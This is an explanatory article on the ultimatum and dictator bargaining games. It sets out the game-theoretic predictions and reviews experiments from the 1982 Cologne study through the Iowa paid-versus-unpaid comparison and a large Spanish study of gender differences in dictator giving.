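# Fairness in Simple Bargaining Games: What the Experiments Found and How They Were Tested

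## The two games and what game theory predicts

The ultimatum game and the dictator game are simple experiments in which two people divide a sum of money (the "pie"). In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, suggests a division, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects it. If the responder accepts, each takes the proposed share; otherwise, both get nothing. In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, divides the pie, and the recipient has to take whatever the dictator leaves. Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first ultimatum experiment in 1982, and economists and psychologists have published thousands of experiments and extensions since.

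Many real negotiations end with a take-it-or-leave-it offer. EconPort's *Ultimatum Game*, a teaching page for experimental economics, gives the examples of a firm's final contract offer to a union, where refusal may mean a strike, and the last price offered in haggling over a new car. But these games are interesting mainly because game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, makes a precise prediction for both, and most people do not behave as predicted.

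*More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) reports that proposers in ultimatum games offer around 40 to 50 percent of the pie on average, and that the most common offer is exactly half. Dictators playing for real money give much less. *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games* (Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues, 1991) reports that about 20 percent of dictators in an experiment at the University of Iowa gave $4 or more out of $10, compared with more than 85 percent of proposers in the paper's ultimatum game. A substantial number of dictators still give something, so the prediction fails in both games, but by much more in the ultimatum game.

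### Working back from the last move

Suppose the pie is $10 and the proposer can offer any whole-dollar amount from $0 to $10. An "offer" means the other player's share, so a proposer who offers $3 is asking to keep $7. Suppose also that both players care only about their own money, and that the proposer knows this about the responder. Game theorists work out what such players would do by starting from the last decision and working back to the first, a method called backward induction.

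The responder decides last. If offered $10, the responder accepts because the alternative is nothing. The same reasoning applies to $9, $8 and so on down to $1. At $0, accepting and rejecting both pay zero, so the responder is indifferent and might do either. Andreoni goes through the same steps in the lecture notes *Ultimatum Bargaining*, using 100 points in place of $10, and finds the same tie at zero.

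The proposer can work all of this out in advance. If the responder would accept a zero offer, the proposer offers $0 and keeps all $10. If the responder would reject it, the best offer is $1, which leaves the proposer $9; offering more would only reduce the proposer's share. If the responder's answer is uncertain, and a zero offer would be accepted with probability *q*, then offering nothing earns the proposer 10*q* dollars on average. Offering $1 earns a certain $9, so offering nothing is better on average only if *q* is above 0.9. In every case, the responder gets at most $1.

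That dollar matters only because it is the smallest unit. If the players can divide the pie in steps of five cents, the proposer keeps at least $9.95. If they can divide it as finely as they like, the only predicted offer is zero, because the proposer could replace any positive offer with a smaller one that the responder would also accept.

In the dictator game, a dictator who wants only money keeps $10 and gives $0. The derivation is simple because the dictator has no tie to break and no reaction from the other player to consider.

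These results make up the standard prediction: $0 or $1 in the ultimatum game, $0 in the dictator game.

### Why the responder's threats do not count

It would be natural to object that the responder has a weapon. Why not threaten to reject anything below $5? Game theory's most familiar solution concept does in fact allow for this. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player could do better by changing only their own. A strategy here means a complete plan. The proposer's is just an offer, but the responder's has to contain an answer to each of the eleven offers, including those that the proposer never makes. (That gives 2,048 possible plans for the responder, in a game that takes a minute to explain.)

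Suppose the responder plans to accept $5 or more and reject anything less. The proposer's best reply is to offer $5, because a lower offer earns nothing and a higher one wastes money. Given that offer, the responder cannot gain by switching plans, because accepting $5 is the best available response. The threat to reject $4 loses the responder no money, since the proposer never offers $4. An equal split is therefore a Nash equilibrium. The same argument works for every amount from $0 to $10, so Nash equilibrium rules out no division. It is also an equilibrium for both players to get nothing. If the responder plans to reject everything, the proposer loses nothing by offering $0, and the responder loses nothing by rejecting it.

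Subgame perfect equilibrium, which the economist Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965, rules out most of these possibilities. A subgame is a part of the game that can stand as a game by itself. Here, each of the eleven offers opens a subgame in which the responder accepts or rejects. A set of strategies is subgame perfect if it is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. Every subgame perfect equilibrium is therefore a Nash equilibrium, but not every Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect. The plan to reject $4 fails this requirement because, once $4 is offered, the responder must choose between $4 and nothing, and a responder who wants only money will take the $4, whatever they threatened beforehand. The proposer can foresee this and has no reason to believe the threat. A responder could make the threat credible by committing to it in advance, say by signing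 a contract to pay a large penalty for accepting less than $5, but that would be a different game, since the rules of the ultimatum game provide no way to make such a commitment.

Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, divide the pie into 40 units, require an offer of at least one unit, and let the responder choose a minimum acceptable offer. Each of the 40 possible offers is then part of a Nash equilibrium, but only the offer of one unit is part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

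They go on to argue that game theorists were wrong to rely only on that one. People may arrive at their behaviour by trial and error rather than careful deduction, and trial and error need not eliminate empty threats. In their computer calculations, large populations of proposers and responders gradually shift towards whichever strategies earn more. Responders who reject low offers lose money only when somebody makes a low offer, so the habit can survive if such offers become rare. Starting with all strategies equally common, the populations often settled on an offer of 9 units out of 40, a little over 20 percent. They settled on the single unit when responders made errors much less often than proposers did. An offer of 9 units is well short of the near-equal offers in real experiments, so this is at best part of an explanation, but it weakens the case for treating subgame perfection as the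 only reasonable prediction.

Another weak point concerns what the players know. *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* illustrates it with a game in which a firm decides whether to enter a market and an established rival decides whether to fight. If the firm stays out, both get zero. If it enters and the rival fights, each loses 2; if the rival gives way, the firm gains 1 and the rival loses 1. The threat to fight is empty, since the rival loses more by fighting than by giving way. Now suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the payoffs are different, so that in a fight the rival would lose nothing and the firm would gain 1, and only the firm knows which case holds. In one equilibrium, the firm enters only in the unusual case. If the rival sees the firm enter, it correctly concludes that the case is unusual, and fights. The firm therefore stays out in the ordinary case. A tiny doubt about the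 other side's payoffs is enough to make the threat effective, and a proposer facing a stranger has at least that much doubt about what the stranger wants.

### Two assumptions in one prediction

The standard prediction rests on two separate assumptions. The first, about reasoning, is that players work out the consequences of each move and act on the result. The second, about motives, is that each player wants as much money as possible and does not care what the other gets. Game theory needs something like the first assumption but not the second, because a player's payoff can stand for anything the player values. When an experiment contradicts the prediction, either assumption could be wrong.

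Weibull (2000), in *Testing game theory*, separates the pieces with a reduced ultimatum game. The proposer can choose only an equal split, which takes effect at once, or a split of 90 percent to 10, which the responder may reject. To predict the 90/10 split, one has to assume five things:

1. The responder prefers 10 percent to nothing.
2. The responder acts on that preference.
3. The proposer knows both of these facts, or thinks them likely enough.
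4. The proposer prefers getting 90 percent to getting 50.
5. The proposer acts on what they know and want.

If proposers choose the equal split, at least one item on the list is false, but the choice alone does not show which. Suppose the first is false because the responder would rather both players got nothing than accept 10 percent, and the proposer knows this. Then the equal split is the subgame perfect outcome, and a proposer who chooses it is reasoning as the theory requires. Weibull objects that experimenters took such choices as evidence against subgame perfection when they had only assumed their subjects' preferences, not measured them.

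Rejections are easier to interpret than offers. A responder who is offered $2 has no strategic problem to solve, because the proposer has already moved and the game ends once the responder chooses between $2 and $0. Anyone who deliberately picks $0 cares about something besides their own money in the game. Güth and Kocher therefore think that the rejection of low offers is more troubling for the self-interest assumption than the popularity of the equal split. An equal split is a Nash equilibrium even between selfish players, but no such equilibrium includes the rejection of a positive offer that the proposer was certain to make.

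A generous offer, by contrast, may come from generosity or from caution. Hoffman and colleagues write the cautious proposer's problem as choosing the offer *y* that maximises *u*(10 − *y*) × *F*(*y*), where *F*(*y*) is the proposer's own estimate of the probability that the responder will accept, and *u* is the value the proposer puts on the money kept. As an invented example, suppose a proposer who wants only the highest average earnings thinks that an offer of $1 has a 20 percent chance of acceptance, $3 a 60 percent chance, $4 a 90 percent chance, and that $5 is certain to be accepted. The expected earnings are $1.80, $4.20, $5.40 and $5.00, so this selfish proposer offers $4. A selfish proposer who dislikes risk may well offer $5. Güth and Kocher report that, given how often real responders reject offers, proposers do earn the most by offering either about 40 percent or half.

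The dictator game removes this ambiguity. Without a responder, the prediction needs only the last two of Weibull's five assumptions, that the dictator prefers more money to less and acts accordingly. A dictator who gives $3 cannot be doing it for fear of rejection. Andreoni sees only two explanations left, that the gift is intentional or that it is a mistake. The difference between what people give in the two games roughly measures how much of the ultimatum offer is due to caution. In the Iowa study, *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994) found that paid proposers and paid dictators behaved significantly differently, and concluded that fairness by itself could not explain the offers.

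### How experimenters set the games up

The prediction concerns two strangers who meet only once. Real people are hard to put in that position, and experimenters make most of the standard design choices to approximate it. Camerer and Thaler (1995), in *Anomalies*, judged dictator results to be sensitive to many details of the design, but ultimatum results to be quite robust to changes in the stakes and in the players' nationality.

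First, the game is anonymous, so neither player learns who the other is, during the experiment or after it. This convention goes back to Sidney Siegel and Lawrence Fouraker's bargaining studies of 1960. Players who met face to face would react to each other's looks and manner, or to already knowing each other, and the experimenter could not tell what had prompted an offer. Putting proposers and responders in separate rooms, as the Iowa experimenters did, makes anonymity easier to believe and stops partners from signalling to each other. Hoffman and colleagues instead put twelve people in one room and gave responders a questionnaire to fill in while the proposers chose, so that nobody could tell who had which role. The ultimatum offers in that experiment did not differ significantly from those at Iowa. In both arrangements the experimenter still knows who chose what, which later double-blind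 procedures prevented.

Each pair plays only once. If they were to meet again, a responder could reject a low offer to get a better one next time, and a rejection would no longer show anything about the responder's motives. But Gale and colleagues hold that a theorist should be cautious about predicting behaviour unless the game is reasonably simple, the incentives are adequate and the players have had enough chance to learn by trial and error. A single play does not give them that chance, so some experimenters run several rounds. The *Ultimatum Game Instructions* of Arkes, Kagel and Mezvinsky, for example, announce nine.

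The experimenter chooses the proposer at random so that the bolder or more experienced participants do not all end up in the stronger role. But random selection may itself affect how participants play. Hoffman and colleagues point out that people often use lotteries to share things out fairly, and a participant who sees the experimenter being fair may feel that they should be fair in turn.

Written instructions give every participant the same rules and let other laboratories repeat the experiment with the same wording. Hoffman and colleagues also had the instructions read aloud, so that each player knew the others had heard the same rules. But the wording can imply more than the rules themselves. The Iowa instructions described the money as "provisionally allocated to each pair", and Hoffman and colleagues thought this made it sound as if the $10 belonged to both players from the start.

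Finally, experimenters pay in cash according to the choices made, so generosity costs the giver money and a rejection costs the responder money. Participants usually also receive a show-up fee that does not depend on what they do in the game. It was $3 in the Iowa study and in most of Hoffman and colleagues' sessions, where participants earned it by arriving on time. The fee helps with recruitment and ensures that a recipient who gets nothing from a dictator, or a responder who turns down an offer, still goes home with some money.

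## The first ultimatum experiment: Cologne, 1982

Several of these design choices were a reaction to older bargaining experiments, in which people sat together and talked until they reached a deal. Werner Güth, a German economist interested in fairness, wanted to avoid the side effects of such meetings, as Güth and Kocher recall. Cooperative game theory, the dominant branch of theory at the time, describes which agreements a group might reach but leaves out the moves that lead to them. Güth wanted a game with explicit moves, and he began with the simplest one, a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, to which he could add more rounds and choices later.

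Models with more moves already existed, such as Ingolf Ståhl's 1972 model, in which two bargainers take turns making offers. Theorists justified such models by pointing to the back-and-forth of real negotiations, but in the solutions the players agreed immediately because delay costs money. A one-round game avoids this mismatch, though Güth does not remember that as an important reason for his choice. He was probably more influenced by experiments of the early 1970s in which people who divided a reward often did so fairly, even though the other side had no say. Those experiments did not show whether people would still divide rewards fairly when the other side could respond.

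Güth got the chance to find out in September 1977, his first month as a professor at the University of Cologne. Two colleagues, Wulf Albers and Günther Bamberg, held a workshop for game theorists and social psychologists and offered money to anyone willing to run experiments. Güth received 1,000 German marks and started preparing the ultimatum experiment and another on auctions. Two students, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze, helped run the sessions and typed the many drafts of the paper.

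### Equal splits before 1982

Nydegger and Owen (1974) got striking results with the older method in *Two-Person Bargaining*. They seated 30 pairs of male undergraduates face to face, paid each student a dollar for coming, and let them bargain freely. Ten pairs were offered another dollar to share if they could agree on how to divide it, and all ten split it equally. Another ten pairs had the same offer, except that one player in each pair could take no more than 60 cents. They also split the dollar equally, although a bargaining theory by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, which divides the gains in proportion to the most that each side could hope for, predicted 37.5 cents for the restricted player.

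The last ten pairs divided 60 poker chips, each worth 2 cents to one player and 1 cent to the other. The best-known solution in cooperative theory, due to John Nash, is the division that maximizes the product of the two players' gains. Here that is 30 chips each, for gains of 60 and 30 cents and a product of 1,800. Every pair instead gave 20 chips to the player whose chips were worth more and 40 to the other, so that both earned 40 cents, for a product of 1,600. To earn equal amounts, each pair accepted a total of 80 cents instead of the 90 cents from Nash's division.

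The lack of any variation among 30 pairs is remarkable but hard to explain. A player who wanted more than half had to ask for it out loud, facing the person who would get less. Either player could block any deal and neither had the first move, so in the simple dollar game they had equal bargaining power, and Nash's theory also predicted an equal split. Nydegger and Owen thought that strangers in an unfamiliar situation fall back on a shared norm of fairness. That may be right, but their experiment could not separate the effect of such a norm from the pressure of a conversation.

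### What the Cologne players did

Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982), in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*, replaced the conversation with a single offer and gave one side the stronger position. Twenty-one pairs of players, all new to the game, bargained over sums of between 4 and 10 marks. They played again a week later.

Falk gives the results in a set of lecture slides, *Bargaining experiments*. In the first round the average offer was 37 percent of the pie. The most common offer was half, which 7 of the 21 proposers chose, and every offer was above 1 mark. A week later the average had fallen to 32 percent, only 2 proposers offered half, and responders rejected 5 of the 21 offers. Falk puts the rejection rate across both rounds at 19 percent of 42 offers, or eight rejections, which implies three in the first round. In seven of the eight cases the responder gave up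 money by refusing; the eighth offer was presumably zero.

The standard prediction failed in both rounds, and the fall from 37 to 32 percent is only weak evidence that players were learning to behave as predicted. With 21 offers per round, a difference of five percentage points could be largely due to chance, and rejections rose as offers fell, so the greedier proposers were not obviously better off. Later experiments with more repetition do not show a steady decline. In a 2010 experiment cited by Güth and Kocher, people played 100 rounds with changing partners and quickly converged on equal shares. A 2011 analysis of many repeated ultimatum experiments found that responders became less willing to accept low offers as they gained experience.

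Both Cologne averages are lower than the 40 to 50 percent that later became typical. The paper also reports more play than these two rounds, since Falk elsewhere counts 79 offers from it. Of those offers, 61 percent were between 40 and 50 percent of the pie, and 8 percent were below 20 percent.

According to Güth and Kocher, some participants followed the theory and worked backwards from the last move, but more often than not they failed to reach an agreement because they had not realised that the other player might find the result unacceptable. A proposer who reasons correctly about a selfish responder loses money when the responder is not selfish. Güth and Kocher also suspect that half was such a popular offer because neither player had earned the money, so neither had an obvious claim to more.

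### The game with two colours of chips

The 1982 paper contains another game, which Güth and Kocher say hardly anyone mentions. The proposer gets two stacks of chips in different colours and sorts them into two bundles. The responder takes whichever bundle they prefer, and the proposer gets the other. The chips differ in monetary value, so the players' total earnings depend on who gets which chips.

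In an invented example, there are four black and four white chips. A black chip is worth 2 marks to the proposer and 1 to the responder, and a white chip is worth 1 mark to the proposer and 2 to the responder. If the proposer puts two chips of each colour in both bundles, each player earns 6 marks. If the proposer puts all the black chips in one bundle and all the white chips in the other, the responder takes the white bundle and each player earns 8. Both divisions give the players equal earnings, but the first gives them 4 marks less in total.

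In the ordinary ultimatum game the total is fixed, and money is lost only if the players disagree. An equal offer therefore does not show whether the proposer cares only about equality or also wants the total to be as large as possible. Güth and his students designed the chip game to separate these two motives. Nydegger and Owen's earlier game with poker chips had raised a similar issue. No division in that game both equalized earnings and maximized the total, and the players accepted a smaller total to earn equal amounts. The Cologne game allowed players to achieve both.

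### A reply from London

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, three economists associated with the London School of Economics, thought that people were drawing too strong a conclusion from the Cologne results. If those results held for bargaining in general, game theory would be useless for predicting it. In *Testing non-cooperative bargaining theory* (1985), they set out to show with a two-round game that the conclusion was unwarranted.

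Player 1 offers Player 2 part of a pie of 100 pence. If Player 2 accepts, the game ends. If Player 2 refuses, the pie shrinks to 25 pence and Player 2 makes Player 1 an offer. If Player 1 also refuses, both get nothing.

The second round is an ordinary ultimatum game with Player 2 as the proposer. If both players again want only money, and each knows this about the other, Player 2 would offer a penny in that round and keep 24. In the first round, Player 2 should therefore refuse anything under 24 pence and accept anything over it. Player 1 can work this out, and so offers 25 pence and keeps 75. (The exact figure can shift by a penny, depending on what players do when they are indifferent.) Unlike the responder in a one-round game, Player 2 can credibly threaten to refuse 10 pence, because refusing leads to 24 pence in the second round. More generally, if the second pie is a fraction *δ* of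 the first, the predicted opening offer is roughly *δ* times the first pie.

The most common opening offer in London was 50 pence, and players refused 15 percent of the 81 opening offers, much like in Cologne. The experimenters then invited the people who had been Player 2 to play again as Player 1. Their most common offer was 25 pence, almost exactly as predicted. Binmore and colleagues concluded that the one-round game was a special case, and that otherwise backward induction predicts behaviour reasonably well once people have a little experience.

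In *Anomalies: The Ultimatum Game*, his 1988 review of the early experiments, the economist Richard Thaler pointed out a problem with the London instructions. The experimenters told participants "YOU WILL BE DOING US A FAVOUR" if you simply maximise your winnings. This is a serious flaw, because an experiment cannot test whether people try to maximise their winnings if the experimenters ask them to. A participant who would have offered 50 pence out of fairness may well offer 25 to oblige the experimenters.

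If everyone read the same instructions, though, the wording alone cannot explain why the most common offer fell from 50 pence in the first game to 25 in the second. Having been Player 2 must have made a difference too. Perhaps people learned from it what refusing was worth, and so how to maximise their winnings. If so, the London players showed that they could follow the logic of a two-round game when told what to aim for. That is evidence of how people reason, but only weak evidence of what they want when nobody gives them an aim.

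The second game had other weaknesses. It had no Player 2, though the participants did not know this. The offers of 25 pence therefore show what experienced players were willing to propose, but not whether another player would have accepted. Falk adds that switching roles makes the whole arrangement fairer. Someone who has had the weaker position may feel entitled to take advantage of the stronger one. A 75/25 split is also less extreme than the 99/1 split that theory predicts in a one-round game with the same pie, so the players may have been willing to go along with the theory only because its prediction was not too unfair.

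### More extreme pies

Güth and Reinhard Tietz tested that last possibility in *Ultimatum Bargaining for a Shrinking Cake* (Güth and Tietz, 1988). They kept the two-round procedure but made the predicted divisions much more lopsided. In some games the pie shrank to one tenth after a refusal, so the predicted opening offer was about 10 percent. In others it shrank only to nine tenths, and the predicted opening offer was about 90 percent because Player 2 could refuse and take nearly all of what remained. The pies were also larger than in London, at 5, 15 or 35 marks, and everyone played two games, switching roles and opponents for the second.

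| Second pie, as a share of the first | Predicted opening offer | Average offer, first game | Average offer, second game |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | about 10% | 24% | 33% |
| Nine tenths | about 90% | 30% | 41% |

None of the averages is close to the prediction. Changing the size of the second pie should have moved offers by 80 percentage points, but it moved them by 6 in the first game and 8 in the second. Güth and Tietz concluded that the game-theoretic solution had "nearly no predictive power" and had seemed to work in London only because it happened to prescribe a moderate division.

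Falk reads the second games as a move towards equal splits and away from the equilibrium. This is clearly true when the pie shrinks to one tenth, since offers rose from 24 to 33 percent when the theory predicted a fall towards 10. It is less clear when the pie shrinks to nine tenths, because the rise from 30 to 41 percent brought offers closer to both an equal split and the equilibrium of 90. Only the first case is evidence against the idea that experience brings people closer to the theory, and it is fairly strong evidence because these players had switched roles, as the London players had.

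Güth and Tietz suggested that people in a two-round game may treat each pie as belonging to whoever has the right to make the offer, and look for a division that respects both claims. This would explain why the second pie affected offers, but much less than theory predicts.

Two American experiments made the London result look more like a coincidence. Neelin, Sonnenschein and Spiegel, in *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Theory of Bargaining*, reproduced it in a two-round game, where players did not split the pie equally, but the theory failed when they added more rounds. Jack Ochs and Alvin Roth (1989) used $30 pies whose value could shrink at different rates for the two players. In theory, only Player 2's rate should affect the opening offer, because Player 1 would get next to nothing in the second round anyway. When the money shrank to 40 percent of its value for both players, offers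 converged on the predicted 40 percent. When it shrank to 60 percent for Player 1 and still to 40 percent for Player 2, the prediction was the same, but Falk reports that offers were statistically indistinguishable from half. Because offers changed when the theory predicted they would not, the players were probably responding to something the theory had not identified.

### Reasoning or motives?

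Players in all the two-round experiments often refused an offer and then asked for less than they had turned down. In the London game, somebody might refuse 30 pence when the whole second pie was 25 pence. Falk calls these counteroffers disadvantageous responses. They followed 75 percent of the refusals in London, 65 percent in the experiments by Neelin and colleagues and 81 percent in those by Ochs and Roth.

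These refusals resemble the rejections in Cologne but are harder to interpret because another round was still to come. Player 2 might refuse 30 pence out of anger at an unfair offer, or because they had not noticed that the second pie was too small to make up the loss. The offers and refusals alone are not enough to tell whether a refusal reflects the player's motives or a mistake in reasoning.

Some later researchers therefore studied players' reasoning directly. Güth and Kocher describe a 2002 experiment by Eric Johnson and colleagues in which players had to use a mouse to look up the size of the pie in each round. Anyone using backward induction has to look at the later pies before making an opening offer. Players often made their first offers without doing so, which means that many of them cannot have been using backward induction, whatever they thought about fairness.

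Other experimenters tested whether practice would help by having people play the last round by itself, then the last two rounds together, and so on back to the beginning, which is the order in which a theorist would solve the game. Güth and Kocher report that this usually did not bring behaviour into line with backward induction either. In the London experiment, a little experience combined with a request to maximise winnings had produced the predicted offer in one game with a moderate solution. But Binmore and colleagues' broader claim, that the one-round game was the exception, did not hold up in the later tests.

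## The Iowa experiment: ultimatum against dictator, paid and unpaid

Researchers added rounds to the ultimatum game mostly to test whether players can reason backwards. The Cologne results had also raised a simpler question about motives, which the extra rounds did not help answer. Do proposers offer half because they think it is fair, or because they fear the responder will reject anything less?

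In the dictator game, the responder cannot refuse, so the dictator has no reason to fear rejection. If fairness is the only reason for generous offers, the distribution of dictators' gifts should match the distribution of proposers' offers in the ultimatum game. The same percentage of dictators as proposers should give half the pie, the same percentage should give 40 percent, and so on down to nothing. This is the fairness hypothesis. Testing it requires only comparing the two distributions, not deciding what counts as fair.

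### A choice between two divisions

In an experiment published in 1986, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler took away the recipient's power to reject the division. Each student could either split $20 equally with an anonymous student or keep $18 and give the other $2. About three quarters chose the equal split.

The three also ran an ultimatum game over $10. According to Hoffman and colleagues, responders marked which offers they would accept before they knew the proposer's choice, and a substantial number were willing to turn down positive amounts. In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, Fehr and Schmidt (1999) list 115 offers from this game and count 75 percent as equal splits. Equal splits were therefore about as common without the veto as with it, as the fairness hypothesis predicts.

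The match is weak evidence, though, because students could give only $2 or $10 of the $20. A student who wanted to give $7 may well have chosen $10 because it was closer. The experiment could not distinguish such a student from one who wanted to give half.

Each student also had only about a one in twenty chance of being paid, according to Bolton, Katok and Zwick (1998) in *Dictator game giving*. Choosing the equal split therefore meant giving up $8 if paid, but only about 40 cents on average. Partly for this reason, Bolton and colleagues left the study out of their comparison of dictator experiments. They cite a 1992 study by Martin Sefton with some evidence that paying a random few produces substantively different results from paying everyone. In the ultimatum game, one student in five was paid, so the two games had different stakes.

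### Two games, with and without money

Sefton also ran the Iowa experiment, with fellow economists Robert Forsythe, Joel Horowitz and N. E. Savin. They circulated the results as a working paper in 1988 and published them in 1994. Their dictators could choose from a wide range of divisions, and in the paid treatments everybody received what they had earned.

The basic experiment had a $5 pie and four treatments: the ultimatum game and the dictator game, each with and without pay. The experimenters ran these treatments in April and again in September to see whether a second group would behave like the first. They then added a $10 version of each paid game. Nobody played more than once.

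First movers sat in room A and their partners in room B. According to the written instructions, the person in room A could propose how much each would receive. The proposal form, which Hoffman and colleagues reprint from their own rerun of the ultimatum game, stated an amount for person B, and person A got the remainder. Person B then ticked "accept" or "reject".

Bolton and colleagues quote the same wording from the dictator game, where the person in room A was also said to "propose" a division. "Propose" is an odd word here because nobody could turn the division down. It may have encouraged dictators to give more, as may the phrase "provisionally allocated". But because the two games used similar language, any generosity it caused should have appeared in both, so the wording is not an obvious explanation for a difference between them.

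Players in the unpaid treatments got only the $3 show-up fee. With a paid $5 pie, a dictator who kept everything went home with $8 and left the recipient with $3. If the dictator gave half, both went home with $5.50.

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanStudy-Bench*, a collection of reconstructed social science experiments, give the size of each group:

| Game | Pie | Paid? | Group size |
|---|---|---|---|
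| Dictator | $5 | Yes | 45 |
| Ultimatum | $5 | Yes | 43 |
| Dictator | $5 | No | 46 |
| Ultimatum | $5 | No | 48 |
| Dictator | $10 | Yes | 24 |
| Ultimatum | $10 | Yes | 24 |

Liu and colleagues describe the total of 230 as the number of students who took part, but it is almost certainly the number of pairs. Fehr and Schmidt record 67 offers from the paid ultimatum games, which is 43 plus 24. Each pair produces one offer, so if the figures were for individual students, there would have been only about half as many offers.

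The dictator results support the same conclusion. Bolton and colleagues report that 79 percent of the $10 dictators gave something. That matches 19 out of 24, but with only 12 dictators the closest possible figures are 75 and 83 percent. There must have been 24 dictators, each with a recipient in the other room, so the experiment involved 230 pairs, or 460 people. With twice as many decisions, chance is a less plausible explanation for a difference between groups.

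### Offers and gifts for real money

Of the 67 paid ultimatum offers, 55 (82 percent) were between 40 and 50 percent of the pie, and none was below 20 percent. These proposers were a little more generous than most. Fehr and Schmidt combine their offers with those from eight other sets of ultimatum games, for a total of 875. Of these, 71 percent were between 40 and 50 percent of the pie, and 3.8 percent were below 20 percent.

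Dictators behaved very differently. Of the 24 who divided $10, five gave nothing and five gave half. The most common gift was $3. Hoffman and colleagues reported that about 20 percent gave $4 or more. That is also five people, so they must be the five who gave half. The other 14 gave something, but less than $4. If everyone gave whole dollars, the average gift was between $2.25 and $2.79.

These gifts also help explain the 1986 result. Scaled down to a $10 pie, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler's two options are gifts of $1 and $5. The most common gift at Iowa, $3, is halfway between them. Somebody who wanted to give $3 could have chosen either option, so the experimenter might have counted them as an equal sharer or as nearly selfish.

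Forsythe and colleagues rejected the fairness hypothesis because paid proposers offered significantly more than paid dictators gave. About four in five paid proposers offered at least 40 percent of the pie, compared with one in five of the $10 dictators. That gap is far larger than chance would produce in groups of this size. If the two groups were otherwise alike, roughly three in five proposers made a near-equal offer for some reason that dictators did not have.

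Fear of rejection probably accounts for most of the gap between ultimatum and dictator offers, but the right to refuse could also affect what people consider fair. Güth and Tietz had suggested that players treat a pie as belonging to whoever has the right to make the offer. Similarly, a responder who can destroy the whole pie may seem to have a better claim to a share than a recipient who can do nothing. A proposer who thought so would offer more than a dictator would give, even if they were sure that the responder would accept anything. The Iowa experiment cannot separate this motive from fear of rejection, because removing the veto removes both.

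The result also doesn't show that fairness is irrelevant. The hypothesis that failed was about the fairness of proposers, and even a selfish proposer may offer half in the ultimatum game because the responder might reject an offer that seems unfair.

The comparison doesn't support the standard prediction either, since only five of the 24 dictators kept everything. The other 19 gave money away even though their partner could not reject the split. They may still have worried about the experimenter's opinion, a possibility the economists at Arizona examined next.

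Forsythe and colleagues tested the fairness hypothesis on first movers' choices alone, so the number of offers responders rejected does not affect the test. The paid games would also have been a poor place to study rejections of very low offers, because no one made such offers. With a $5 pie, 20 percent is $1, so no responder at Iowa faced an offer of a few cents. Proposers presumably kept offers that high because of how they expected responders to react.

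### What changed when the money was imaginary

In the unpaid treatments, players faced the same choices but knew that they would go home with $3 whatever happened, so an unpaid dictator who wrote down $2.50 for the other person gave up nothing. Forsythe and colleagues found that dictators gave significantly different amounts with and without pay, and that the unpaid dictators were more generous.

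This is a problem for anyone who wants to measure generosity by asking people what they would do. Someone who imagines having $5 to divide may describe the person they would like to be, or may not think hard about what they would give up. When dictators divided real money, much of this generosity remained, but not all of it. Later studies have not always found the same effect. For example, *Paying 1 or nothing in dictator games* (2024) found no significant difference in average gifts, although unpaid choices were more concentrated around the equal split.

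The effect of pay is harder to predict for ultimatum offers than for dictator offers. In both games, real money makes each extra dollar offered more costly to the person offering it, which is a reason to offer less. In the ultimatum game, a rejection also costs the proposer real money, which is a reason to offer more. The two effects could cancel out, or either could be stronger.

Offers in the unpaid ultimatum game also differed significantly between the April and September groups, even though the rules were the same. The paid groups behaved alike in both months, in both games. The unpaid players may have been responding to something the experimenters did not control, or the difference may have been due to chance.

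The unpaid treatments are a poor basis for testing the fairness hypothesis, because a comparison of unpaid proposers with unpaid dictators might give one answer in April and another in September. Forsythe and colleagues would have had no sign of this problem if they had run the experiment only once and without paying subjects. The case against the fairness hypothesis therefore rests on the paid games, where the second round of sessions produced the same pattern as the first.

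### Five dollars or ten

The $10 games were a first check on whether $5 was too little to make people take the game seriously. The proportion of the pie that dictators gave did not differ significantly between the $5 and $10 games. With $10, paid proposers also still offered significantly more than paid dictators gave, so the main conclusion did not depend on the smaller amount.

Most of the Iowa dictators seem to have thought in proportions, so the amount they gave grew roughly in line with the amount they had. A selfish dictator would have kept the extra $5, and one who gave a fixed sum, say a dollar to be polite, would have given a smaller proportion of the larger pie.

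Only 45 paid dictators divided the smaller pie and 24 the larger one, and a comparison of groups that small could easily miss a difference of 15 percentage points in the proportion who gave nothing. It is therefore safer to conclude only that doubling the pie had no large effect. Even the larger pie was just $10, so the result is weak evidence of what people would do with a month's wages.

### How typical were the Iowa dictators?

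Twenty-four people are enough to show that dictators behave differently from proposers, but too few to estimate precisely how much dictators give. Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of many dictator experiments, found that dictators gave an average of about 28 percent of the pie. The average for the $10 dictators at Iowa was somewhere between 22 and 28 percent, so they were typical or perhaps slightly less generous.

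Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025), in *Gender differences in dictator giving*, ran a much larger version at Jaume I University in Castellón, Spain, to test whether women give more than men. Earlier studies had disagreed, often because they had too few participants to detect a modest difference. A previous meta-analysis had put the gap at four percentage points, so the researchers planned for at least 484 men and 484 women, which would give them an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap that size. Between 2020 and 2023, they had 1,161 people, mostly in their twenties, divide €10 with an anonymous partner. The average gift was 31 percent.

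| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Number of dictators | 675 | 486 |
| Average gift | 35% | 25% |
| Median gift | 40% | 23% |
| Most common gift | 50% | 0% |
| Gave something | 92% | 75% |

The gap between men and women was ten percentage points, and adjusting for age, reasoning ability, personality and several other factors reduced it to 7.5. About 85 percent of men and women combined gave something, compared with 79 percent of the $10 dictators at Iowa.

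The averages are close to Iowa's, but the distributions differ. The most common gift at Iowa was 30 percent of the pie. In Spain it was half among women and nothing among men, so an average of 31 percent describes neither group's most common choice. Iowa had only 24 dictators, and a couple of them choosing differently could have changed the most common gift, so it would be a mistake to read much into the popularity of $3.

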